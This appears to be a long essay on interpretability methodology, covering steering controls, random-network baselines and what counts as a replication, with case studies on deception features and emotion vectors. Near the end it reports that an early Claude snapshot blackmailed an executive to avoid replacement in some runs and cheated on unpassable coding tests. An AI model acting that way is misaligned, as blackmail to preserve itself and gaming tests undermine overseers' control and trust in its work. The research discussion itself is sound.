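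Every feature in the random groups had already passed a steering test for deception. The comparison can therefore show that the top ten have a stronger effect than other deception features, but not that deception features do more than unrelated ones. Even the first conclusion is uncertain. Lim and colleagues changed each feature by five times its existing strength, which does nothing where the strength is zero. The top ten were active on 55% to 95% of prompts, so they may have had a larger effect because they were active more often. The p-value below 0.001 must also depend on an assumed shape for the distribution, because the best possible rank against 100 random groups is first out of 101, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.01.

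A feature set can pass a random-set control and still do something other than what researchers hoped. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, ablating the top 200 features, 0.3% of a dictionary, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of ablating random sets of the same size. This comparison showed that the effect was specific to those features, but not what the effect was. The paper attributes it to induced hallucination rather than better-calibrated refusals, as its title indicates.

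### Dose, reversal and removal

If a feature drives a behaviour, adding more of it should produce more of the behaviour, and subtracting it should produce less. An effect that changes gradually with steering strength is hard to attribute to one lucky setting. If adding and subtracting the feature have opposite effects, general damage to the model is also hard to blame, because damage tends to grow with steering in either direction.

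In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, turning the top ten features up made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, as expected. But it also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had previously withheld it. Turning the features down had also caused disclosure, so deception does not simply rise and fall with these features. A departure from the expected pattern is less damaging to a claim when it occurs only at one extreme of steering strength. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, the fabrication score crept back up at the highest strength, as one would expect if a real effect gave way to disruption.

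A smooth curve doesn't show what the feature represents, because a flattery direction that partly tracks reply length could also produce one if longer replies contain more praise.

Turning a feature down is often a different intervention from ablating it. In Lim and colleagues' set-up, a feature with strength 2 becomes 2 + 5 × 2 = 12 when researchers turn it up and 2 − 5 × 2 = −8 when they turn it down. An ablation would set it to 0. The model never produces a strength of −8 by itself, so its behaviour at that strength is poor evidence about what the feature normally contributes. Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses the feature, provided that no other component compensates.

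### Features chosen from thousands

Suppose a chatbot praises bad poems half the time, and researchers steer 10,000 features that have no effect on flattery, testing each on ten prompts. The chance of ten flattering replies out of ten is 1 in 1,024, so about ten features will get a perfect score by chance. On ten new prompts, steering any one of these features will produce about five flattering replies. If researchers pick a feature because it scored best among thousands, they therefore need to test it on new prompts, however high its original score.

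Testing on new data guards against chance results but doesn't correct a flawed measure. Lee and colleagues selected their features on one set of personal data and evaluated them on another, but, as they point out, they used log-probability for both steps. If the features that lower log-probability most are the ones that disrupt the model most, they will lower it on new data as well.

Blind scoring means that whoever judges the replies, human or model, does not know which intervention produced them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which tested whether models report emotional states that researchers inject into their activations, used a blind judge for replies without a usable category, four injection strengths, and a sham condition. It also compared reports made with the injected state to reports based on the text alone. Llama answered "a non-emotional push" in 15 of 120 trials after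 researchers injected a fear direction, and in 20 of 120 when given only the text. Without that comparison, the 15 replies could have been mistaken for a response to the injected state. Blinding cannot rule out that the model is responding to the text, so the comparison is needed to test for this.

### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses identified parts of the brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analyses had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has a worse form of this problem. Probes, SAEs and even causal methods can return plausible explanations for randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing.

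The paper's example is BERT, an older language model that researchers often probe. The researchers replaced its trained weights with random ones, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations for each sentence. Some components of these averages correlated with the review's sentiment (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to attribute to chance, because even a random network produces different activations for "wonderful" and "awful", so a probe can learn which words go with which label even though the network computes nothing about sentiment.

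The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

1. *Estimation error.* The result varies with the seed, dataset or settings, or researchers ran many tests without a correction.
2. *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when researchers look for one direction and the model has none.
3. *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the steering vectors that no behavioural score could tell apart.
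4. *Mismatch between measurement and claim.* Researchers show that a probe can read sentiment, for instance, and report that the network computes it.

The BERT example combines the first and the fourth. More data helps only with the first.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks with random weights. If B random networks give scores T₁ to T_B and the trained network gives T, the p-value is

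p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. In a larger version of the BERT experiment, with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every trained layer clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the researchers probed for parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer runs.

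Another experiment used probes on Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of the variation the probe predicts) of about 0.45. Adding random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, while trained layers raised it slightly. Training had added some geographical structure, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

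A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so nobody can check whether steering makes it praise bad poems. Steering experiments therefore need null comparisons in which the model can still write coherent text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists some that could work, including shuffled labels.

Random baselines also weaken the common argument that SAE features can be trusted because the SAE performs well as a whole. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which they froze the encoder or the decoder at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse when the model ran on their reconstructions. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points closely matched ordinary trained SAEs, and sometimes beat them. When probes used the five best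 features together, the frozen versions trailed by 3% to 8%. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The comparison doesn't show that any particular steering result is false, because a single feature can still pass the controls above.

### A null from the same procedure

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, built a null from shuffled labels that caught an error a random direction missed. Models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned it in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still drew on the expert's opinion.

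In Llama-3.2-3B, a fitted direction predicted with an R² of about 0.95 which option the expert had named. Erasing this direction moved the model's token probabilities at the start of the explanation by 0.28% of the shift that a different expert opinion would have caused. The confidence interval for this effect excluded zero, and the effect was larger than that of a random direction with the typical geometry of the model's activations. Many papers would have stopped there, but Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction should have carried no information about the expert's choice, yet erasing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

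The general rule is to subtract:

specificity = effect of the tested direction − effect of the null direction.

Steering along a random direction shows the effect of a typical push, while steering along a direction fitted to scrambled labels shows what the fitting procedure produces when there is no real signal to find. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling the labels also changed which options the procedure compared, so this control does not perfectly isolate the labels' effect.

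Erasing two directions of length 1 can change an activation by different amounts. Erasing (1, 0, 0) from the activation (2, 1, 3) removes 2 units, while erasing (0, 1, 0) removes 1. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the edits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edits for the scrambled direction were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those for the tested direction, so the comparison was fair. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, one test passed every criterion, but the edit for the tested direction was about three times as large as for the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as for the random one. Eftekharizadeh reports this as a pass but warns that the difference in edit size could explain it.

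Eftekharizadeh fixed the criteria before looking at the test data, so they could not change in response to that result. He split the questions into three sets, one for building the method, one for settling the remaining choices and one for running the final test once. The results from the 1B model also show why the last set was necessary. Erasing the direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the second set, with an interval that excluded zero, but the effect on the test set was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

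A claim can fail such a test and still be true, because the model might use the expert's opinion through another layer or in a form that one direction cannot capture. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the evidence did not establish that the model uses the opinion.

### The deception features in Llama 70B

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt of AE Studio report a steering result that surprised them. They ran the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. They told the model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. After it replied, they asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment. In each trial, they steered two to four features drawn at random from a set with labels related to deception or roleplay.

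When Berg and colleagues suppressed the roleplay features, the model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials. When they amplified them, it did so in 16%. If the model had been playing a part when it claimed experience, amplifying roleplay should have produced more such claims. Berg and colleagues suggest that, taken at face value, the result means models may be roleplaying when they deny experience. Readers can assess the steering result without deciding whether any model is conscious.

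The steering experiment by Berg and colleagues included several of the relevant controls. They varied six features one at a time between −0.6 and +0.6, with ten seeds per setting, and all six showed the same pattern. Steering a feature in opposite directions had opposite effects, which general damage to the model would not readily produce. The judge, another language model, received only the question and the answer, with no information about the steering.

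They also steered in three other conditions: after an instruction to write about the history of Rome, after one to generate ideas about consciousness, and with no opening at all. The model did not claim experience in any of the 20 trials per condition. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% in each condition, still far below 96%. So suppressing the features does not make the model answer yes to this question in every context.

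The paper reports no results from steering with random directions or with unrelated features from the same SAE. Its p-value of 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ all but rules out chance in sampling the replies, but it comes from comparing 48 affirmative answers with 8 and involves no other feature. It is therefore unclear whether the effect is specific to these features, particularly because the outcome is a yes or a no. Steering along almost any direction will favour one answer at least slightly, so steering the opposite way will favour the other. If six unrelated features each had an even chance of favouring either answer, all six would agree 1 time in 32. The six features in the paper are probably not independent, since their labels overlap heavily, as in "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "Acts of deception and dishonesty".

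The sample replies suggest another explanation. With the features suppressed, the model gave clipped answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now." and "Focus on the present state. Yes.", which echo the opening instruction. With the features amplified, it called itself a machine that maintains an illusion of awareness, and called its words a fabrication. Amplifying features about pretence may have just made the model talk about pretence, which in this context leads it to answer no. Suppressing them may have kept its answers closer to the instruction. Following the same opening with a different yes-or-no question, where yes is plainly false, would help separate a claim about experience from a general tendency to agree. Another useful test would be to show the steered model's first reply to an unsteered copy and ask that copy the original question, as in the text-only comparison of *All Quiet on the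 Neural Front*.

Berg and colleagues tested a third rival explanation, that suppressing these features weakens chatbots' training to deny being conscious. They steered the same features on prompts involving violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, which training also discourages. With the features suppressed, average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. This counts against the idea that suppression removes all trained restraints. But suppression could weaken a restraint without changing the model's responses, and scores this close to the minimum would not reveal that. Denials of consciousness may also depend on a different mechanism from refusals to write violent text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that ablating a refusal direction in other open-weight models increased introspective reports, which makes the third explanation more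 credible. Berg and colleagues say they cannot exclude partial unlearning.

The paper also offers a result on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, as evidence that the features govern honesty in general. The model's answers were truthful 44% of the time under suppression and 20% under amplification. This comparison doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification made it less truthful. The judge also had to call every answer either truthful or deceptive, so an answer that steering had garbled could count as deception. A coherence score for each condition would help distinguish garbled answers from deceptive ones.

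The feature labels also may not be accurate. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that obvious examples of lying failed to activate features labelled for deception in a set of SAEs for Gemma models. That finding may not hold for Goodfire's SAE, but it is a reason to check what these features respond to before calling them deception features. The experiment also doesn't show whether the features contribute to denials when nobody steers the model, which an ablation would test. Berg and colleagues describe steering as adding a scaled version of the feature, so a negative value subtracts the direction even where the feature was inactive.

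Berg and colleagues mention in their limitations that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this is the actual explanation, since the deception features would then have nothing to respond to. That would explain why amplifying roleplay did not produce more claims of experience, but it does not by itself explain why there were fewer.

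The experiment therefore provides good evidence of an effect for one opening and one question, some evidence of specificity, and very little evidence about content or use. No outside group appears to have published a direct test of the result. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) is not independent, because it began at AE Studio and used the company's steering software, and it studies a different behaviour by steering features linked to antisocial traits. *The Secret Agenda* steered more than 100 hand-picked features in the same Goodfire SAE, but in a game about lying. Llama's weights are public, so an outside group could rerun the original prompts and add the missing comparison with unrelated features.

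## What counts as a replication in interpretability

Suppose the laboratory in the invented case publishes its chatbot's weights along with the code for its flattery experiment. Outsiders can now check the finding in at least five ways:

- *Reproduction.* They run the laboratory's code on the same model and data and see whether they get the same numbers.
- *Re-implementation.* They write new code from the description in the paper and run it on the same model and data.
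- *Direct replication.* They carry out a new study that keeps every feature of the original procedure thought to matter. They might collect fifty new bad poems in the way that the laboratory collected its own.
- *Conceptual replication.* They test the same claim by a different procedure or measure, for example with a probe instead of an SAE.
- *Extension.* They test whether the finding holds somewhere that the original study did not cover, such as in another company's chatbot.

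Papers use "replication" for most of these. Ronge and colleagues titled part of their study "Replicating Anthropic's Results", although they used a different model and different SAEs. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a paper on evaluating interpretability research, uses "replication" for tasks such as finding the circuit that predicts indirect objects in sentences, which earlier researchers had already mapped.

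Some definitions from other fields contradict each other, so they don't settle what counts as a replication in interpretability. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects many of them. For Drummond, reproducibility requires changes to the experiment and replicability avoids them. The US National Academies use "reproducibility" for repeating the same computation and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies. Even re-implementation has several names. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a NeurIPS conference programme, treats it as a test of whether work is robust. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls it independent reproducibility, as opposed to dependent reproducibility, which reuses the original code.

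Saying which parts of a study changed is more informative. The table lists these changes for a steering experiment, and its last row gives the component claim that each kind of repeat mainly tests.

| Part of the study | Reproduction | Re-implementation | Direct replication | Conceptual replication | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Same | Same | Same | New model |
| Prompts | Same | Same | New, collected the same way | Same or new | Same or adapted |
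| Feature-finding method | Same | Same, new code | Same | Often different | Same, fitted again |
| Seed | Same | Same if possible | New | New | New |
| Layer | Same | Same | Same | Chosen again | Chosen again |
| Strength | Same | Same | Same | Tuned again | Tuned again |
| Scoring | Same | Same rule, new code | Same | Often different | Same |
| Analysis | Same | Same, new code | Same | Adapted to the new measure | Same |
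| Claim tested | None directly; checks the reported numbers | Effect, by exposing coding errors | Effect, and specificity if there are matched controls | Content or use, depending on the new procedure | Generality |

These are typical cases, and a single study can mix them. The conceptual column needs the most care. If a group replaces steering with ablation, it tests whether the model uses the feature, which the steering experiment did not show. A negative result would not contradict the original experiment, but it would contradict a paper that had concluded from steering alone that the model uses the feature.

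A failed replication is easier to explain when only one part of the study has changed. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, repeated 102 of its experimental conditions on a second collection of texts with the same seeds, scoring and statistics. An analysis involving newlines, which accounted for 32 of the conditions, turned out to be specific to the first collection. Because only the texts had changed, the researchers could attribute the difference to them.

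When so much is kept the same, a successful replication gives less evidence about whether the result holds in other circumstances. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes this as a trade-off. Investigators who have only a written description are less likely to get the original result, but if they do, the result has held even though they made their own choices wherever the description didn't specify what to do.

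### Resampling an experiment

Philosophers disagree about which of these repeats count as replications, and about how much any of them can achieve. In *What Is a Replication?*, Machery (2020) divides an experiment into the things experimented on, the treatments, the measurements and the setting. Researchers treat one of these components as a random factor if they sampled its items from a larger population that they want to draw conclusions about, and as a fixed factor if their conclusions concern only the items they used. For Machery, researchers replicate an experiment when they draw a new sample for the random factors to assess whether the original experiment is reliable. If they change a fixed factor or sample from a different population, the new experiment is an extension.

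In the flattery study, the prompts are a random factor because the laboratory wants to know about bad poems in general, not only the fifty it used. The weights are a fixed factor if the paper is about this chatbot. Repeating the study with fifty new poems is therefore a replication, while repeating it with a new chatbot is an extension.

Machery considers "conceptual replication" a confused notion because it covers both replications and studies that change a fixed factor. Suppose a laboratory scores flattery with a language model, and outsiders repeat the study with human raters. Their study is a replication if the laboratory regarded its judge as one of many acceptable measures, because they have drawn another measure from the same population. If the laboratory's claim was about that judge's scores, the outsiders have changed a fixed factor. Machery concludes that researchers should stop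 arguing over whether direct or conceptual replications are more valuable, because the dispute rests on a bad classification.

Critics of the resampling account think the dispute remains. Matarese (2022), in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, argues that the distinction between direct and conceptual replication is meaningful and that the new account only redefines the words. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that the account is too restrictive about what researchers can generalize from a replication and that it misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalization. They also think it overlooks a deeper disagreement about values and how science should distribute its resources. Whatever terms it uses, an interpretability group with a limited compute budget still has to choose between testing fifty new poems and testing a new model.

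In practice, the populations are often vaguely defined. The first collection of texts in the Mamba-2 study came from Wikipedia and the second from the Pile, a much broader collection. The second run was a replication if the researchers meant to sample from English text in general, but an extension if they meant to sample from encyclopedia articles. The experiment alone doesn't show which they meant, and counting every small change of population as an extension would leave hardly any replications.

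Random seeds are an exception because researchers draw them at random from a known set, which psychologists can rarely do with participants. The account therefore works well for seeds and tolerably for prompts, and it at least requires researchers to state which population their prompts represent.

### Repeating a mistake

Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, worries more about what an experiment has found than about whether the result would recur. Her main example is the Mozart effect. In 1993, Rauscher, Shaw and Ky reported that people did better on a spatial reasoning test after listening to a Mozart sonata. Two groups used other measures and did not find the effect, and Rauscher conceded that it was confined to the kind of spatial reasoning her test measured. Another critic suggested that the sonata worked because it was upbeat and put people in a good mood, in which case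 the effect would not be specific to Mozart.

Repeating the original experiment with the same sonata and the same test could not have decided any of this. A direct replication can rule out random error, where the first result was a fluke, but not systematic error, where researchers attribute a real effect to the wrong feature of the experiment. Even calling a new experiment "the same" as an old one requires a judgment about which features matter, which Feest calls an individuation judgment. For example, a psychologist who ignores room temperature has assumed, perhaps wrongly, that it is irrelevant.

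She argues that conceptual replication does not solve the problem because it begs the question. Someone who repeats the experiment with a different piece by Mozart assumes that being by Mozart is the relevant feature, which is what is in doubt. If the new piece is slow and the effect disappears, the researchers cannot tell whether they have failed to replicate the Mozart effect or have tested something else. She recommends that scientists form and test hypotheses about specific systematic errors, which she would call exploration rather than replication.

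The mislabelled coffee feature shows how closely this applies to interpretability. Other researchers could have repeatedly steered with it on the same prompts, or written new texts about coffee, without noticing the mistake. Trying "coffin", as Ronge and colleagues did, only makes sense if you already suspect that the feature follows the spelling.

Feest limits her conclusion to the kind of psychology she discusses. One of her premises is that two experiments can never be identical, since they at least take place at different times. This premise is weaker for software, because a computer can repeat a steering experiment almost perfectly. But this repeatability strengthens the other half of her argument, since a perfect copy of an experiment has every systematic error of the original.

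Defenders of replication can reply to her that a conceptual replication does not beg the question, because it might fail. Researchers assume that the probe and the SAE both pick out flattery, say in advance that the second study will count as a replication of the first, and learn something if the results disagree. Defenders can also reply that nobody can investigate a systematic error without a stable result. The comparison between coffee and coffins would have been useless if the feature had responded to different words each time.

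The second reply is right, and the requirement is easy to meet in interpretability. The first is only partly convincing. It explains why a failure would be informative, but systematic error does the most harm when both studies succeed. For example, if the SAE feature and the probe both track the length of replies, the two studies may agree for the wrong reason. Announcing the second study in advance does not prevent this.

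The same defence distinguishes two kinds of study that people call conceptual replication. One keeps the variables but measures them differently, for instance by having people rather than a language model rate the praise. The other tests the same theory with new variables. If the theory is that the feature represents a wish to please the user, turning it up should also make the chatbot agree when the user says something false. Finding no extra praise in the new ratings would cast doubt on the original finding. But if the chatbot still corrects false statements, that counts against the theory about pleasing the user, and the finding about poems can stand.

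### Results that count either way

*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim. A positive result must raise confidence in the claim and a negative result must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Nosek and Errington reject the common idea that a replication is a study that repeats the original procedure. They also report that in six large replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences, 90 of 190 published claims (47%) replicated.

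Many studies meet only half of this condition. People count a successful "conceptual replication" in favour of the original claim, but when one fails, they say that the method or the population was different. Nosek and Errington call such a study a generalizability test. They suggest that researchers ask whether an inconsistent result would make them less confident in the claim, and commit to an answer before seeing the data.

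The university group's study in the invented case fails this test. It used a different method on a different model, and if that model had not praised any bad poems, hardly anyone would have concluded that the laboratory was wrong about its own chatbot. The study would have been a replication if the laboratory had first claimed that any chatbot with similar training has a flattery feature that other methods can find. Whether a study is a replication therefore depends partly on what the original researchers committed themselves to, so people may disagree about it, as Nosek and Errington accept.

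What counts as a replication can also change as knowledge improves. Otto Loewi showed that a frog's vagus nerve releases a substance that slows the heart, but he and others later failed to repeat the experiment. Loewi had originally used winter frogs, and the failed attempts had used summer frogs, whose hearts are much less sensitive to the substance. Scientists had regarded these attempts as replications, but now had reason to think they were tests of something different. The example is encouraging but also a little dangerous, since anyone whose finding fails to replicate can hope that some undiscovered condition explains the failure. Nosek and Errington admit that a failure never proves the original result false. But if failures accumulate and the claim is limited to ever narrower conditions, it eventually becomes irrelevant.

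They still see a use for repeating procedures closely. When a theory is too vague to specify which conditions matter, copying all of them is a reasonable substitute. Most steering studies are in this position, because no theory predicts which layer or strength should work for a given concept.

### Four hard cases

**Rerunning released code** with the same seed should return the same numbers whether or not the claim is true, and it will reproduce any bug in the code. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which repeated an experiment on how models plan rhymes, found a mistake of this kind in its own scoring. Lines counted as successes when they only repeated the word that steering had injected. Correcting for this reversed the sign of the effect, an error that rerunning the original code would not have revealed.

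Rerunning is still useful because it can reveal that the published numbers do not come from the published code. It is sometimes hard work. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) checked a paper on how models handle facts and counterfactual statements. The original code was public but spread over several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes before they would run. The researchers ran the experiments on the original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and then on Llama 3.1 8B. This order is sensible because if code works on the original models and then gives a different result on a new one, the new model is the likely reason. A group that goes straight to the new model cannot rule out a fault in its code.

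**Rewriting the code from the paper** is more likely to expose a bug or a poor design choice than rerunning the original code, because the person rewriting it has to decide what each step should do. But it takes much longer and earns little credit, so many errors in interpretability code probably go unnoticed. Rewriting also tests whether the paper describes its method completely. *Planning or Improvisation?* had to work backwards to plausible steering strengths and baseline probabilities because the rhyme study it repeated had reported neither. When a rewritten experiment gives a different result, either program may be wrong, or the paper may have left out an important detail. Comparing the two programs step by step can usually show which, if the original code is available.

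**Retraining the SAE with another seed.** For Machery this is a replication if the original paper treated the seed as a random factor, and the claim that SAE training finds a flattery feature seems to require that. But only some of the new SAE's features resemble the old ones, and feature 4,217 in one SAE has no connection with feature 4,217 in the other. The replicators have to decide which new feature, if any, is the flattery feature. They could choose the one whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with the old one, or the one whose label fits best. If they instead choose whichever new feature produces the most flattery, they are almost bound to succeed, because they have selected it by the outcome they meant to test.

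If no new feature matched, that would be evidence that SAE training does not reliably find the feature, but not that the laboratory's steering result was false. The chatbot's weights have not changed, so adding the old direction to its activations would have the same effect as before. Retraining the SAE tests the method of discovery. Testing the effect of the discovered direction requires new prompts and matched controls.

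Ronge and colleagues moved to another model family, running Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of 32 SAEs, one for each layer and each with about 32,000 features. Compared with the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, they changed the weights, model size and SAEs all at once. Under Machery's account, this would be an extension, unless the original researchers had treated Claude as a sample from a population of models.

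Nosek and Errington's question is more useful because its answer depends on the claim being tested. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported particular features of one model, and no result from Llama can show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature did not exist. But a feature that confuses coffee with coffins does count against the general claim that SAEs yield features people can interpret and steer with. The same experiment is therefore a replication of the general claim and a generalizability test of the particular one. However, a few chosen examples can refute only the claim that the method always works, and Ronge and colleagues present theirs as a caution against hasty generalization.

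### A sample of one model

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, so changing any of these produces a new instance. If researchers want to draw conclusions about language models in general, each instance is one observation, just as each person is one observation in a psychology experiment. A steering study that tests thousands of prompts on one instance therefore has a sample size of one for that purpose. The additional prompts only make the estimate for that instance more precise.

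Finding a feature in one model establishes little about how common it is across models. If a share p of all models has the feature, the chance that n randomly chosen models all have it is pⁿ. At the usual 5% level, one positive result rules out only values of p below 0.05. Nine positive results out of nine rule out values below about 0.72, and ruling out everything below 0.95 requires 59 out of 59.

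The real situation is worse, because companies release models for commercial reasons and, as Trott points out, the available ones are not a representative sample of possible models. Many also resemble one another in architecture and training data, so nine models may provide far fewer than nine independent observations.

To count how many models have a feature, we first have to know what it would mean for two models to have the same one. In his essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper that finds two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of a small model, at positions 1 and 2. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same heads to do this job in a retrained copy. If anything carries over, it must be something other than the head numbers. Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond.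 The table gives an example of each for the flattery feature.

| Axis | What the two mechanisms share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job. | Removing either one makes its model praise bad poems less. |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training. | Both emerge after the same number of tokens. |
| Positional | They are in a similar place, absolutely or relative to the model's depth. | Both are about halfway up the stack of layers. |
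| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways. | Both receive input from a component that detects requests for feedback. |
| Configurational | They have a similar geometry in the weights or activations. | In both models, the flattery direction makes the same angle with the politeness direction. |

A finding can replicate on one axis and fail to replicate on another. Trott considers the functional axis the only one strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on the other axes would make it more plausible that the circuits do it in the same way.

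He tested two of the axes on about the simplest mechanism available, the 1-back attention head, which directs attention from each token to the one just before it. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, he measured

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)],

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j. In a sentence of three tokens, a head that gives 0.9 of its attention from the second token to the first, and 0.7 from the third to the second, scores 0.8.

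The models came from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released intermediate versions and several random seeds. Trott took nine seeds of each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ran each one at 16 points in training on sentences from ten English stories.

The heads appeared at about the same time in all four model sizes, with strong 1-back attention emerging at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in their highest scores over training. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores. On average, trajectories correlated at 0.99 between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and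 level off will correlate strongly. The shared onset is better evidence, but most of the 16 points fall in the first 1,000 steps, so small differences in timing after that would be hard to see.

Position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and its position varied even more across model sizes. If someone repeats a steering study on a new model, steers at layer 10 because the original study did, and sees no effect, they may have steered at the wrong layer. They need to search for the layer again and confirm the result on held-out prompts.

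Trott's results do not show that the heads have the same function, because he measured where they direct their attention and did not intervene on them. He also deliberately chose an easy case, one family of models trained on the same data. Findings that did not carry over there would be unlikely to carry over anywhere. A flattery feature is less likely to carry over than a head that attends to the previous token. Attending to the previous token helps a model predict the next one, which is what it is trained to do, so training encourages many models to learn it. Flattery is a concept that people brought to the model, and two models might divide the same behaviour into different features.

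Trott grants that generalization is not a concern for a developer that only wants to understand its own model, though he thinks most of the field aims at general claims. But such a developer will probably want the finding to hold for the next version of its chatbot, which is another model instance if it has new training data or new initial parameters.

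## Partial replication, when only some parts of a finding reappear

A partial replication recovers some of a finding's claims but not others. In the invented case, suppose one outside group finds a direction in an open model that tracks flattery in the text but has no effect on what the model writes. A second group finds a direction that makes the model flatter people but mostly tracks the length of replies. Both groups could announce that they had replicated the laboratory's finding, although they recovered different claims and neither found a direction that both tracks and causes flattery, as the laboratory's is supposed to.

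The word "partial" can also mislead, because it covers both claims that failed a test and claims that nobody tested. For example, a study that reads activations but never steers doesn't test for a steering effect. Readers who learn only that a finding "partially replicated" can't tell whether the other claims failed or went untested.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Outside groups have tested one recent finding unusually often. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". Anthropic calls them emotion vectors and says they influence the model's behaviour. It distinguishes this from any claim that the model feels something.

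To obtain the vectors, the researchers had Claude write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out the procedure. There were 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. The researchers ran the stories through the model again and recorded activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They averaged these from the 50th token of each story onwards, then over all the stories for an emotion. If mₑ is the average for emotion e, the direction is

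dₑ = mₑ − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171.

This is a difference of means, with all the emotions together as the comparison set. The researchers also removed the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral dialogues, enough of them to account for half of that variation.

They then used principal component analysis to study how the 171 vectors were arranged. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. In Claude, the first component accounted for about 27% of the variation and the second for about 14%. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated, position on the first component correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant the emotion is), and position on the second correlated at 0.66 with arousal (how agitated or excited it is).

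The steering results attracted more attention. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, gives the rates as 72% with "desperate" and zero with "calm". The model was an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the released version rarely blackmails.

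A second test used programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. Without steering, the strength of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt and fell once a cheating solution passed. This correlation fits the claim that the model uses the vector, but does not by itself establish it.

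The finding includes several claims. The arrangement of the vectors suggests that they represent emotions, and the blackmail and cheating results are evidence that they affect behavior. An outside study can confirm the first claim without testing the second.

### Valence reappears and arousal often does not

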